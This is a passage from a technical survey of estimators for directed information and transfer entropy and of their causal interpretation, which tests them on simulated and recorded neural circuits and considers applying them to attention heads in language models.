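A fixed k is wasteful because predicting the next symbol requires a long look back after some histories but not others. Context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, avoids choosing a single k. It counts the symbols that followed each recent history, or context, of every length up to a maximum depth D. If a context has been followed by three 0s and one 1, the estimated probability of another 0 is (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. Adding ½ to each symbol's count prevents any probability from being zero. The algorithm then mixes the forecasts from short and long contexts. At each context, it starts with equal weight on treating all histories that end in that context alike and on separating them by the symbol one step further back, then adjusts the weights based on the data. The running time is proportional to n.

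Jiao and colleagues run the algorithm twice, once on Y alone and once on the sequence of (X, Y) pairs. This produces two forecasts for each value of Y, one that uses X and one that doesn't. They build four estimators from these forecasts. Two use relative entropy, Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode values from a distribution p with a code designed for q.

- Î₁ takes the probability that each forecast gave to the value of Y that actually occurred, and averages the logarithm of their ratio. It can take any value, positive or negative. Its average error shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/√n.
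- Î₂ uses the entropy of each whole forecast instead of the probability of the one value that occurred. It stays between −log₂ b and log₂ b. Its average error shrinks at least as fast as (log n)^(3/2)/√n.
- Î₃ averages the relative entropy between the forecast of Y with X and the forecast without it. It is never negative. It converges to the true value, but Jiao and colleagues proved no rate.
- Î₄ makes a similar comparison for the joint forecast of the next X and the next Y. It is never negative either, and again there is a proof of convergence but not of a rate.

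They also proved that no estimator can guarantee an average error that shrinks faster than 1/√n for all sequences, so the errors of Î₁ and Î₂ are within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The guarantees again require D to exceed the joint memory and Y alone to have the same short memory, so truncation bias remains.

In a simulation with a binary source and a noisy channel, all four estimates approached the exact value of 0.236 bits. Î₂ and Î₄ moved smoothly, and Î₁ was the most erratic. On daily stock market data, Î₁ and Î₂ were sometimes negative, which Jiao and colleagues suggest may be because the market isn't stationary. Î₃ and Î₄ are never negative by construction, so they can't provide this warning that an assumption has failed. The warning would be useful for activations across token positions, which aren't stationary either.

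In *Causal Structure Identification from Corrupt Data-Streams*, Subramanian, Lamperski and Salapaka (2020) extended the method to conditioned values and proved that it converges. Their main result is about noisy measurements. Suppose sequences 1 and 3 both influence sequence 2, and nothing influences 1 or 3. If the recording of 3 is noisy, the conditioned values will show false links from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 3. The noisy record of 3 does not fully reveal its own past, and 2 contains traces of that past, so 2 helps to predict 3. Sequence 1 also helps, because accounting for its influence on 2 makes the traces of 3 clearer. Even an exact estimator would find these false links, because they come from the noise in the recording. Sorting activations into coarse bins loses information about the past in the same way, so it can create false links even in a perfectly recorded network.

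### Nearest neighbours

Binning is unnatural for activations, which are continuous. Nearest-neighbour methods instead treat two moments as alike if the numbers are close. *Causal conditioning and instantaneous coupling in causality graphs* (2012) starts from the identity

I(A;B|C) = H(A,C) + H(B,C) − H(A,B,C) − H(C)

and estimates each entropy from the distance between every data point and its K-th nearest neighbour. Where points are close together, the probability density is high. But the four terms involve spaces of different dimension, so the distances and their errors differ and do not cancel.

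Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger solved this for mutual information in 2004 by measuring the distance only once, in the full space, and Frenzel and Pompe extended the idea to conditional mutual information. For directed information, A is the recent and present values of X, B is the present value of Y, and C is the recent values of Y. For each moment i, the analyst finds the distance to the K-th nearest neighbour when A, B and C are all taken into account. The analyst then counts the other moments that are closer than this in C alone (n_C), in A and C together (n_AC), and in B and C together (n_BC). The estimate is

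ψ(K) + average over i of [ ψ(n_C + 1) − ψ(n_AC + 1) − ψ(n_BC + 1) ]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits.

Apart from small corrections, the formula compares two fractions. The first, n_BC/n_C, is the share of moments with a similar past of Y that also have a similar present value of Y. The second, K/n_AC, is the same share among moments where X is similar too. If X adds nothing, the two fractions are equal on average and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. *Evaluation of mutual information estimators on nonlinear dynamic systems* (2008) compares choosing K to choosing the bins of a histogram, with a large K corresponding to a few wide bins. A large K blurs detail but makes the estimate steadier.

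*k-NN Estimation of Directed Information* (Murin, 2017) derives two nearest-neighbor estimators, which differ in how they measure distance, and gives a method for choosing the memory length from the data. In simulations, the estimators worked well with a few thousand samples and detected both linear and nonlinear influence. Known convergence guarantees require a smooth joint density, which deterministic activations may not have.

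The method fails when there are too many dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that holds four of them on average has a side 2% as long in two dimensions, 46% as long in 10 dimensions and 92% as long in 100, so the "nearest" neighbours are hardly near. Each extra step of memory adds one dimension per sequence even when X and Y are single numbers, so a window of four past values requires 10 dimensions. Tsur and colleagues put the practical limit for the usual search methods at about 10 dimensions. They consider one promising approach to be estimating the information between many low-dimensional projections of the data.

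Yellapantula and colleagues kept the dimension low by thinning out their samples, so that a few past values covered 150 milliseconds. They made an estimate for every ordered pair of electrodes in each of 52 time windows. The patient with the most electrodes had 136, which required 954,720 estimates, not counting those made from shuffled data.

### Models of spike trains

Another approach is to assume a formula for how the past affects the present. Quinn and colleagues designed one for spike trains, the sequences of brief electrical pulses that a neuron emits. As Tsur and colleagues describe the method, the analyst divides time into bins of about a millisecond, each containing either a spike or none, and models the target's firing rate λ as

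log λ_i = α_0 + α_1 Y_(i−1) + … + α_J Y_(i−J) + β_1 X_i + … + β_L X_(i−L+1)

This is a generalized linear model, meaning a weighted sum passed through a fixed function. The analyst finds the weights that make the observed spikes most probable. This problem has no misleading local optima. The analyst repeats the fit for different values of J and L, with a penalty of (J + L)(log n)/2n to discourage long memories. The best-fitting model gives the entropy of Y causally conditioned on X. If that model has L = 0, it does not use the source, so the estimate is zero.

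A separate estimator based on data compression, such as the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, gives the entropy of Y on its own, and the directed information is the difference. This partly avoids the truncation problem, because compression does not require Y alone to have a short memory. Quinn and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value for stationary sequences with finite memory, if the model is correct.

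When that condition fails, the method can miss influence entirely. For example, if X is a series of fair coin flips and Y records whether the last two flips matched, the true rate is 1 bit. But neither flip alone gives any information about Y, so the best weights are all zero and the method finds no influence. The advantage of the method is that the model needs few parameters, so short recordings may be enough. For continuous signals with Gaussian noise, the same approach reduces to linear regression and Granger causality, which also miss influence that appears only when inputs are combined.

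### Neural estimators

The most recent methods leave the comparison of histories to a neural network trained for the purpose. This is a second network, separate from the one under study. Tsur, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces*, call their version DINE, for directed information neural estimator. It is based on the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which expresses the relative entropy of two distributions P and Q as the solution to an optimization problem:

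D(P‖Q) = maximum over f of { E_P[f] − log E_Q[e^f] }

Here f is any function that scores each value, and E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q. The maximum is strictly a supremum, and natural logarithms give the result in nats. The score should be high for values typical of P and low for values typical of Q. According to *Data-Driven Optimization of Directed Information over Discrete Alphabets* (2023), the best score is the logarithm of a value's probability under P divided by its probability under Q, plus any constant. The formula is useful because it requires only samples from P and Q.

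To apply it, DINE compares Y with pure noise. The directed information rate equals

D( Y_i given the past of Y and X up to now ‖ noise ) − D( Y_i given the past of Y ‖ noise )

where the noise is uniform over the range of Y. The noise cancels in the subtraction. In the original noisy copy, Y by itself looks like noise, so the second term is zero and the first is the whole rate.

A separate recurrent network estimates each term. The first receives the history of Y and a candidate for its present value, and the second also receives X. At every step, each network scores the true present value and a random one. Training increases the average score of the true values minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of the random ones. The analyst then evaluates both networks on the data and subtracts the first result from the second.

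Tsur, Aharoni and colleagues proved that the DINE estimate converges to the true rate for any jointly stationary sequences in which one long recording is representative, including sequences with long memory. But there is no guarantee for a recording of any given length, and the estimate depends on how well the networks are trained. An imperfectly trained network underestimates its own term, at least with plenty of data. Since DINE subtracts one network's term from the other's, poor training of the network that receives only Y makes the estimate too high, and poor training of the other makes it too low. An analyst can't tell from the final estimate alone which error occurred.

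*TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) replaces the recurrent networks with two transformers, which can attend directly to any value in a fixed-length window. A mask prevents them from using later values. TREET estimates transfer entropy over that window, defined to include the present value of X, so the quantity matches a term of Massey's sum with the past limited to the window. This brings back truncation bias, although the windows can be far longer than a table of counts would allow.

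Neural estimators handle high dimensions better than the alternatives, but how much better is uncertain. Tsur, Aharoni and colleagues cite an error bound for the neural estimator of ordinary mutual information that inspired DINE. With n samples, the bound grows with the dimension d only as d^(3/2)/√n, plus a term that depends on the size of the network, and it applies to sufficiently regular distributions with a bounded range. In a later survey, Tsur and colleagues nevertheless say that all the estimators for continuous data suffer from the curse of dimensionality.

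| Method | Suitable data | What its developers or later analysts proved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in counting | Few possible values, short known memory | Error of order 1/√n, or 1/n if the true value is zero | Table grows as (ab)^(k+1) |
| Context trees | Few possible values, memory shorter than D | Error close to 1/√n for Î₁ and Î₂ | Number of contexts still grows exponentially with D |
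| Nearest neighbours | Continuous, up to about 10 dimensions | Convergence for mutual information with smooth densities | Fails in high dimensions |
| Generalized linear model | Spike trains | Convergence if the model is correct | Misses influence that the formula cannot express |
| DINE | Continuous or high-dimensional | Convergence, with no rate | Depends on training |
| TREET | Continuous, with a long but fixed window | Convergence to the windowed value | Truncation and training |

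### All pairs among 1,000 heads

A language model with 40 layers of 25 attention heads each has 999,000 ordered pairs of heads, or 487,500 if the analyst considers only links from an earlier layer to a later one. If the analyst reduces each head's output to one 4-byte number per token, recording 1 million tokens of text takes 4 gigabytes. Keeping the full vectors, with 128 entries each, would take 512 gigabytes.

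The number of pairs is not the main obstacle. Yellapantula and colleagues computed directed information for about as many pairs in a single patient, and the same recording can be used for every pair. Tsur and colleagues report a bound for the plug-in estimator under which the recording length needed to estimate all pairs to a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of sequences. If counting takes a hundredth of a second per pair, all the pairs take less than three hours. DINE takes more computation. The network that receives only Y can be shared by all sources with the same target, but the other network has to be trained for each pair. At one minute per pair, training would take 694 days on one processor or 17 hours on 1,000.

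Memory is a much greater problem. With eight bins per head and k = 1, the false reading for unrelated heads averages 0.003 bits, which is tolerable. With k = 2 it rises to about 0.17 bits, and with k = 3 there are more combinations than tokens. A million tokens therefore allow a memory of only one or two tokens, far fewer than the 500 from which Lubana and colleagues predicted activations. Cutting the past this short will make many values too high. The excess will differ between heads, because it depends on how much the discarded part of a target's past would have helped predict the target. A head that tracks the topic of a whole document could rise in the ranking as a target for this reason alone. A neural estimator with a long window would reduce the problem but require more computation.

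Using the full activation vectors rules out most of the methods. Two attention heads have 256 dimensions combined, even before past activations are included, which is too many for nearest-neighbour estimators or for counting how often values occur. The remaining options are neural estimators, parametric models, or projecting the vectors onto fewer dimensions.

Significance tests do little to help choose among the pairs. If none of the 999,000 links existed, a test at the 5% level would still report about 50,000 of them. To keep the chance of even one false report below 5%, the analyst can lower the threshold for each pair to 0.00000005, but a shuffling test would then need about 20 million shuffles per pair. Also, all the heads respond to the same text, so hardly any true value will be exactly zero, and with enough tokens almost every pair will test as significant.

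Conditioned values are even harder to estimate. To measure the influence of one head on another given the remaining 998, a table would need at least 2^998 cells, even with two bins per head and no past values. A linear model is feasible because, with five past values of every head, it has only about 5,000 weights per target, which a million tokens are enough to fit. However, it would miss any influence that depends on a combination of heads.

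## How well has it recovered known connections between neurons and circuits?

Researchers need a circuit with known wiring to check a measure of influence between neurons, and they rarely have one in living brains. *Incremental Mutual Information* notes that anatomical maps show which connections exist but not how strong they are, and that electrodes outside the cells usually can't confirm a connection between two particular neurons. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, in which researchers choose the wiring, generate activity and test whether an estimator recovers the wiring.

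An estimator can succeed by detecting that two neurons are connected, finding which one drives the other, or ranking connections by strength. For an artificial network, the wiring diagram already gives the connections and their direction, so only the ranking would be new. Most studies, however, have tested detection and direction.

### Simulated neurons

In *Estimating the directed information to infer causal relationships in ensemble neural spike train recordings*, Quinn, Coleman and colleagues (2010) simulated six neurons with six connections among the 30 ordered pairs. They ran the simulation 20 times, generating 160 seconds of activity each time. Pairwise directed information was positive for all six connections, but also for eight pairs with no direct connection. For example, neurons C and E both received input from A, so the activity of each helped predict the other's. Conditioning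 on other neurons removed most of these false links and kept all six real ones in every run. In 11 runs, one or two false links between E and F remained, with values well below their margins of error.

The test was fairly easy because the simulation used the same formula for firing rates that the estimator fits, and the connections were strong. The pairwise directed information was about 0.4 of the target's entropy for one connection and about 0.9 for another. Quinn and colleagues found that most of these fractions were between 0.001 and 0.01 in a monkey's brain.

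A similar method did as well on nine neurons. Kim, Putrino and colleagues (2011) described it in *A Granger Causality Measure for Point Process Models*. They compared the probability of a neuron's spikes under a model that included every neuron's history with the probability under a model that left out one source neuron. The logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of time steps, estimates a conditioned transfer entropy. With 100 seconds of data, the method recovered the wiring exactly, including which connections were excitatory (making the target fire more) and which were inhibitory (making it fire less). Kim and colleagues also simulated networks with 8 to 64 connections, 50 times each. The share of false links among those reported stayed at or below the intended level, but it exceeded that level in a separate test with noise about as strong as the signal. This simulation, too, used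 the same kind of formula as the estimator.

Other estimators have worked without that advantage. de Assis and de Assis (2016), in *An Application of Directed Information to Infer Synaptic Connectivity*, used context trees and found that positive estimates correctly predicted the connections between simulated neurons. *Assessing functional connectivity of neural ensembles using directed information* reports that directed information can find connections better than correlation in physiologically realistic simulations, and also gives their direction.

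Tian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal connectivity measures for pulse-output network reconstruction*, simulated a larger network of 100 excitatory neurons. They used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, and connected each ordered pair of neurons with probability 0.25. They calculated pairwise transfer entropy with a window of one step and scored it by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen connected pair has a higher value than a randomly chosen unconnected pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 1 when all connections were equally strong, even if the analysis included only 20 of the neurons. It fell to 0.90 when the strengths followed a distribution measured in experiments.

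Pairwise values work surprisingly well, given that they include indirect influence. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of a single spike, which changes the target's probability of firing by less than 0.01. If the influence passes through an intermediate neuron, the two changes multiply to less than 0.0001. Transfer entropy is proportional to the square of the change, so its value is roughly 10,000 times smaller for the indirect route than for a direct one. An artificial neuron can depend heavily on a few of its inputs, in which case indirect influence is not negligible.

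With stronger connections, pairwise values are less reliable. Young, Neveu and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring functional connectivity through graphical directed information*, simulated 11 continuous signals with ten connections. Each signal was a weighted sum of earlier values and its own Gaussian noise. Their measure leaves out the source's present value, so it is a transfer entropy in the terms used here. Five of the ten highest pairwise values belonged to false links. When Young and colleagues used a neural estimator to condition on all the other signals, the ten highest values belonged to the ten real connections. In a nonlinear version of the network, two of the ten highest pairwise values belonged to false links, and again none did after conditioning. An analyst who did not know that there were ten connections would also have to decide how many of the highest values to accept.

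Borges, Lameu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference of topology and the nature of synapses*, subtracted the transfer entropy in one direction from that in the other and recovered all 256 connections among 64 simulated neurons. They then simulated 277 neurons with the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system has been completely mapped, and again identified the connected pairs. Only the wiring came from the worm, not the activity or the choice of which connections were inhibitory. A disadvantage of the subtraction is that two neurons that drive each other equally would get a value near zero.

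| Study | Simulated system | Measure | Real links found | False links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn and colleagues | 6 neurons, 160 seconds, 20 runs | Conditioned directed information | All 6 in every run | 1 or 2 in 11 runs |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 neurons, 100 seconds | Conditioned Granger measure | All | None |
| Tian and colleagues | 100 neurons, equal strengths | Pairwise transfer entropy | All, with a suitable threshold | None, with the same threshold |
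| Borges and colleagues | 64 neurons, 4 million samples | Difference of transfer entropies | All 256 | None |
| Young and colleagues | 11 Gaussian signals, 100,000 steps | Pairwise transfer entropy | 5 of 10 in the top ten | 5 in the top ten |
| Young and colleagues | The same signals | Conditioned transfer entropy | All 10 in the top ten | None in the top ten |

### Living brains

In real recordings, researchers can usually judge only whether the results look plausible. Quinn and colleagues analysed 500 seconds of spikes from 37 neurons in the motor cortex of a monkey reaching for targets. Many of the links ran along one diagonal of the electrode grid, which might match waves of electrical activity known to cross this area. This pattern is encouraging but doesn't confirm any particular link. They also applied conditioning to only a few small groups of neurons, so many of the links may be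 indirect.

Kim and colleagues recorded 15 neurons in the motor cortex of a cat and found more links while the cat was reaching than while it held a posture. The difference remained when they cut the reaching data to about as many spikes as the posture data. Four neurons appeared to excite themselves, which is highly unusual. To find out why, Kim and colleagues simulated five neurons and hid two of them from the analysis. The method recovered the wiring among the other three, but it also wrongly showed one of them exciting itself, because the excitation passed through the hidden pair. An artificial network doesn't have this problem, because the analyst can record every component.

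Tian and colleagues report AUC scores of 0.95 to 0.97 for recordings from the cortex of living mice, but they had no map of the synapses. They assumed that the transfer entropies of connected and unconnected pairs each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted two such curves to the measured values, and used the result as the "ground truth". The scores therefore show that the values can be divided into two groups with little overlap, but not that the pairs in one group are connected by synapses.

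Some checks on direction use the known order of events. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2017) analysed brain scans of 14 students in *Discrete Dynamic Causal Modeling and Its Relationship with Directed Information*. The primary visual cortex should respond to a picture before a region that processes scenes does. Their fitted model showed a stronger influence in that direction when the students looked at pictures, but not at rest. They describe this as consistent with their earlier results from directed information.

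Tauste Campo (2020), in *Inferring neural information flow from spiking data*, reviews other applications, including one to recordings from the thalamus and cortex of monkeys that had to detect a touch. He points out that a statistical dependence between two neurons can come from a synapse between them, or from a third neuron or a stimulus that affects both.

The check closest to an intervention comes from Yellapantula and colleagues' study of patients with epilepsy. Clinicians had electrically stimulated sites on the surface of the patients' brains to find where stimulation disrupted speech. Combining signal power with measures of each site's place in the network, calculated from directed information, predicted these sites better than signal power alone. However, the stimulation did not test how strongly one site influenced another.

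### Ordering connections by strength

Tian and colleagues varied the strength of the connection between two simulated neurons and found that transfer entropy grew with its square, so doubling the strength quadruples the value. For a single pair, then, a larger value does mean a stronger connection. Comparing different pairs is harder because the value also depends on how often the neurons fire. Their formulas imply that, for weak influence and a window of one step,

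T(X → Y) ≈ (Δp)² / (2 ln 2) × p_X(1 − p_X) / [p_Y(1 − p_Y)] bits

where p_X and p_Y are the probabilities of a spike in one time step, and Δp is the change in Y's firing probability after a spike in X. If spikes are rare, a source that fires twice as often gets about twice the value for the same effect per spike. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to know the source's total influence, but not for someone who wants to know the strength of the synapse. Tian and colleagues leave the estimation of strengths from these values to future work.

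The simulation by Quinn and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They expected the connection from B to D to have a higher value than the one from A to C because its weights were larger (a total of 17.5 rather than 14.4), and it did. But B also fired more than A, with about 25,000 spikes to A's 18,000. Both differences raise the value, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Quinn and colleagues did not calculate the true values either.

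Wang and colleagues derived an exact relation for two brain regions with Gaussian activity. The next value of each region is a weighted sum of both regions' current values, plus noise. Let A be the weight from region 1 to region 2. An observer who knows region 1 is uncertain only about the noise. An observer who doesn't know it is also uncertain about region 1's contribution, whose variance is A² times that of region 1. Half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances gives

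½ log₂(1 + cA²) bits per step

where c is the variance of the activity divided by the variance of the noise. The value rises with the size of A, so the order is correct if c is the same for every connection, which Wang and colleagues assume. With A = 0.5, the value is 0.16 bits if c is 1 and 2.35 bits if c is 100. A weak connection to a quiet target can therefore rank above a strong connection to a noisy one.

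Conditioning introduces a different distortion. In the Gaussian network of Young and colleagues, some signals formed a chain. For a link in the middle of the chain, the conditioned value is

½ log₂(1 + β²s²/t²)

where β is the weight of the link, s is the size of the source's own noise and t is that of the target's noise. The source's noise matters because the rest of its activity comes from earlier signals, which the analysis already takes into account. Suppose that β and t are both 0.5. The value is 0.5 bits if s is 1, 0.16 bits if s is 0.5, and 0.007 bits if s is 0.1. The connection is equally strong in all three cases, but the measure gives the source almost no credit when it mainly passes on what it receives.

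The type of connection also affects the measured value. Borges and colleagues gave 128 excitatory and 128 inhibitory connections the same coupling strength, and every inhibitory connection had a higher value than every excitatory one. They consider this a success because it reveals which connections are inhibitory, but it would be a serious error for someone ranking connections by coupling strength. However, connections with equal coupling may still have different effects on the target, and Borges and colleagues did not measure those effects separately.

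### Neurons that behave alike

Young and colleagues also tested their method on a model of the feeding circuit in the sea slug *Aplysia*. They measured the strength of each connection as the change that activity in the first neuron caused in the minimum current needed to make the second fire. Using pairwise values from 400 seconds of simulated activity, they detected many real connections but also several false ones, because the circuit produces a rhythm in which many neurons fire together. Conditioning reduced the false connections, but it also greatly reduced the values for two strong real connections, from neuron B51 to B64 and from B64 to CBI2.

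The reason is that B64 and B4 fire at almost the same times, so once B4 is known, B64 adds little to the prediction of CBI2. If two neurons behaved identically and only one was connected to a target, their pairwise values would be equal and their conditioned values would both be zero, so no amount of data would show which one was connected. Young and colleagues conclude that in such circuits pairwise values tend to indicate false links, while conditioned values tend to miss real ones.

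In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete (2020) simulated networks and tested methods that infer connections by fitting a model of the network. Even with unlimited data from every neuron, these methods tended to report connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was highly correlated. This happens when the fitted model differs from the true dynamics, as it always does to some extent in practice. Das and Fiete did not test directed information, but many of its estimators also rely on a fitted model.

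### A microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. For the Granger analysis, they averaged transistor activity in each region of the chip, much as an electrode averages the activity of many neurons, and tested whether each region's past activity helped predict activity in another region.

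The analysis correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, influences the status bits, and that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But it wrongly reported influence between independent parts of the decoder in *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*. Even the correct links revealed little about what the processor was computing.

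The chip is the most similar of these systems to a trained artificial network, because it is deterministic and its design is known. The results differed between games although the circuit was the same, just as directed information in a trained network depends on the inputs. But the study is limited evidence against directed information. A linear Granger analysis can miss a processor's logical operations, and averaging over a region hides most of what individual transistors do. The study doesn't show whether a better estimator applied to single transistors would have done better or worse.

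### Conditions that an artificial network lacks

In the successful simulations, each neuron or signal had some variation of its own. Quinn et al. and Kim et al. drew every spike at random, Tian et al. gave each neuron its own random input, and Young et al. added separate noise to each signal in the Gaussian network. This variation makes it possible to tell sources apart. In a trained network, all the components respond to the same input and usually have no noise of their own, so many may behave alike.

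Noise is not strictly necessary, however. The first 64-neuron simulations by Borges and colleagues had none. Their model neurons are deterministic but chaotic, so tiny differences between them grow quickly, and the analysis kept only one bit per sample. As a result, each neuron's sequence of bits was hard to predict from its own past, even though the equations determined it completely. Borges and colleagues add that the coupling must not be strong enough to synchronise the neurons fully, because their differences then disappear. A network that processes an input in a single pass has no such dynamics to create differences between its components over time.

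The simulated circuits were also sparse. The networks of Quinn, Tian, Young, Borges and their colleagues had about 2% to 25% of the possible connections, so connected pairs differed clearly from unconnected ones. In a standard fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The analyst then has to compare thousands of real connections with one another, and this is the task for which there is the least evidence that the method works.

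Long recordings are the only condition that an artificial network meets easily. If a spike changes the target's firing probability by 0.01 and both neurons fire equally often, the formula above gives about 0.00007 bits per step, which is below the 0.00009 bits needed for significance after 100,000 steps in the simplest test of directed information. Detecting such weak connections in an animal may take hours of recording, during which the animal moves, tires and learns. With a trained network, the analyst can run more inputs while the weights stay fixed.

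## Does a larger value mean a larger causal influence?

If an analyst knew the exact directed information between every pair of components, ranking the values would show which components best predict which others. The ranking might not show which components have the most effect. To check whether it does, the analyst must first define effect.

### Observing and intervening

Under Judea Pearl's definition, X has a causal effect on Y if the distribution of Y depends on the value X is set to by an intervention. The definition uses a set of equations, one per variable, that describe how each variable depends on its direct causes and on noise. An intervention that sets X to x, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

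*Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) gives the example of a message that passes through an encoder, a noisy link and a decoder. The mutual information between the original message and the decoded one is symmetric. But changing the original message changes the decoded one, whereas replacing the decoder with a device that always outputs the same word has no effect on the original.

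Observing a value and setting it can lead to different predictions. If X and Y both copy the same fair coin flip, an observer who sees X = 1 knows that Y = 1, but an experimenter who sets X to 1 learns nothing about Y, which still follows the coin.

### Raginsky's result

Raginsky showed how directed information fits into Pearl's theory. For two sequences, the result requires that each value depends only on earlier values (Y_i may also depend on X_i) and on independent noise of its own. No hidden third variable may affect both sequences. Then

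P(Y^n | do(X^n = x^n)) = P(Y^n || X^n = x^n)

The left side is the distribution of Y after an experimenter sets the whole X sequence, and the right side is the causally conditioned distribution, which uses X only up to the current step. The two sides are equal because the intervention removes the equations that generate X and keeps those that generate Y. Ordinary conditioning, P(Y^n | X^n), also uses later values of X, which Y may have influenced.

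The difference between observing and intervening can be measured in bits. The joint probability of the two sequences is P(x^n || y^(n−1)) × P(y^n || x^n). Dividing by P(x^n) and rearranging gives

P(y^n | x^n) / P(y^n || x^n) = P(x^n || y^(n−1)) / P(x^n)

The average logarithm of the right-hand side is the backward directed information, I(Y^(n−1) → X^n). The average logarithm of the left-hand side is the relative entropy between the distribution of Y given an observed X and its distribution when an experimenter sets X. For the pure-noise channel whose sender repeats each output, the backward directed information is n−1 bits, even though setting the inputs has no effect on the outputs.

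The backward value therefore measures how misleading it is to treat observations of X as interventions, not how strongly X affects Y. If the backward value is zero, the forward value has a causal meaning, because it is the average relative entropy between the distribution of Y after an experimenter sets X to one of its usual sequences and the distribution of Y without intervention. The noisy copy with error probability 0.1 has a backward value of zero, so its forward value of 0.531 bits per step measures a causal effect. With feedback, the forward value is harder to interpret, because it averages over naturally occurring pairs of sequences rather than those an experimenter would produce.

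### A shared input

Two components of a neural network usually violate the condition about hidden variables, because both depend on the network's input. Suppose the input Z is a sequence of fair coin flips, which component A repeats immediately and component B repeats one step later. A and B are not connected, but B's next value always equals A's current value. The pairwise directed information from A to B is therefore 1 bit per step, even though setting A to any other sequence would leave B unchanged.

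Raginsky's more general version of directed information, which measures the difference between observing and intervening for any two sets of variables, behaves similarly. When two variables share a cause but neither affects the other, it equals their full mutual information in both directions.

The usual remedy is to record the common cause and adjust for it:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over z

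This is Pearl's back-door adjustment. It works, for example, if Z contains all the direct causes of X. Raginsky proved that it also works for any other set Z of variables that X does not influence, provided that the gap between observing and intervening is zero once Z is known. Tsur and colleagues suggest first using directed information to find and adjust for common causes, then measuring the strength of the remaining links with conditional mutual information.

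The formula also needs the distribution of Y for every combination of x and z, a requirement that trained networks usually do not meet. In the coin example, A always repeats Z, so the recording has no cases where they differ. If A occasionally misread the coin, such cases would exist and would show that B follows Z. Similarly, the direct inputs to a neuron in a trained network fix its activation. No recording will contain the same inputs with a different activation, but an experimenter can easily create this combination by overwriting the activation.

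### Influence that the target's past hides

Even without a common cause, conditioning on the target's past can hide an influence. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes two components that copy each other at every step. If they start with different values, each alternates between 0 and 1. The transfer entropy between them is zero because each is perfectly predictable from its own past, even though each determines the other's next value. Schamberg and Coleman note that in this kind of system, directed information can be zero even when the source is in some sense the sole cause of the target.

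The recordings would be identical if each component ignored the other and inverted its own last value, so no measure based on observation could distinguish the two systems. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) therefore calls the example somewhat unfair and adds copying errors, with probability ε at each step. The exact directed information rate is then H(2ε(1−ε)) − H(ε), while the mutual information between a source value and its copy is 1 − H(ε). The mutual information measures the causal effect, because nothing else affects both the source value and its copy.

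| Error probability | Directed information rate (bits) | Effect of the source on the next value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.531 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.919 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the error probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the effect grows by almost three-quarters, while the directed information falls by almost three-quarters. An analyst who used directed information to compare two such pairs would rank them in the wrong order. Janzing and colleagues found a similar problem in a version with Gaussian values. As the noise shrinks, the effect grows without limit, but the transfer entropy stays at half a bit.

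### Influence that sources have jointly

In *Information Flows?* (2016), James, Barnett and Crutchfield raise a different objection, that these measures can assign to one source information that two sources provide only jointly. In their first example, X is a series of fair coin flips, and each value of Y is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the previous values of X and Y, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about Y. Yet neither the past of X alone nor the past of Y alone provides any information about Y. Considering X first would assign the whole bit to Y's past instead. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to the two sources jointly, and that assigning it to X overestimates the flow from X.

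The second example from James and colleagues has two independent coins and a third series that records whether their previous flips matched. The transfer entropy from each coin to the third series is 0 bits, even though the two coins together determine it. Conditioning on the other coin raises each value to 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, but the third series has only 1 bit of entropy. James and colleagues say that directed information "inherits the same flaws" because it is essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

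The explanation is that conditioning on a second source does not simply subtract that source's influence. Partial information decomposition, a framework that James and colleagues use, divides the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts: redundancy R, synergy S, and the unique contributions U₁ and U₂ of each source. Then

- both sources together provide R + U₁ + U₂ + S,
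- source 1 alone provides R + U₁,
- source 1 provides U₁ + S when source 2 is known.

Conditioning therefore removes the redundancy and adds the synergy. James and colleagues suggest that U₁ alone might be a suitable measure of flow, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate U₁.

*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) checks all 16 logic gates with two binary inputs. It uses fair, independent inputs and compares the sum of the two pairwise values with the entropy of the output. The conditioned values in the last column follow from the same probabilities.

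| Type of gate | Number of gates | Output entropy (bits) | Pairwise values | Missing from their sum | Conditioned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Copies or inverts one input | 4 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
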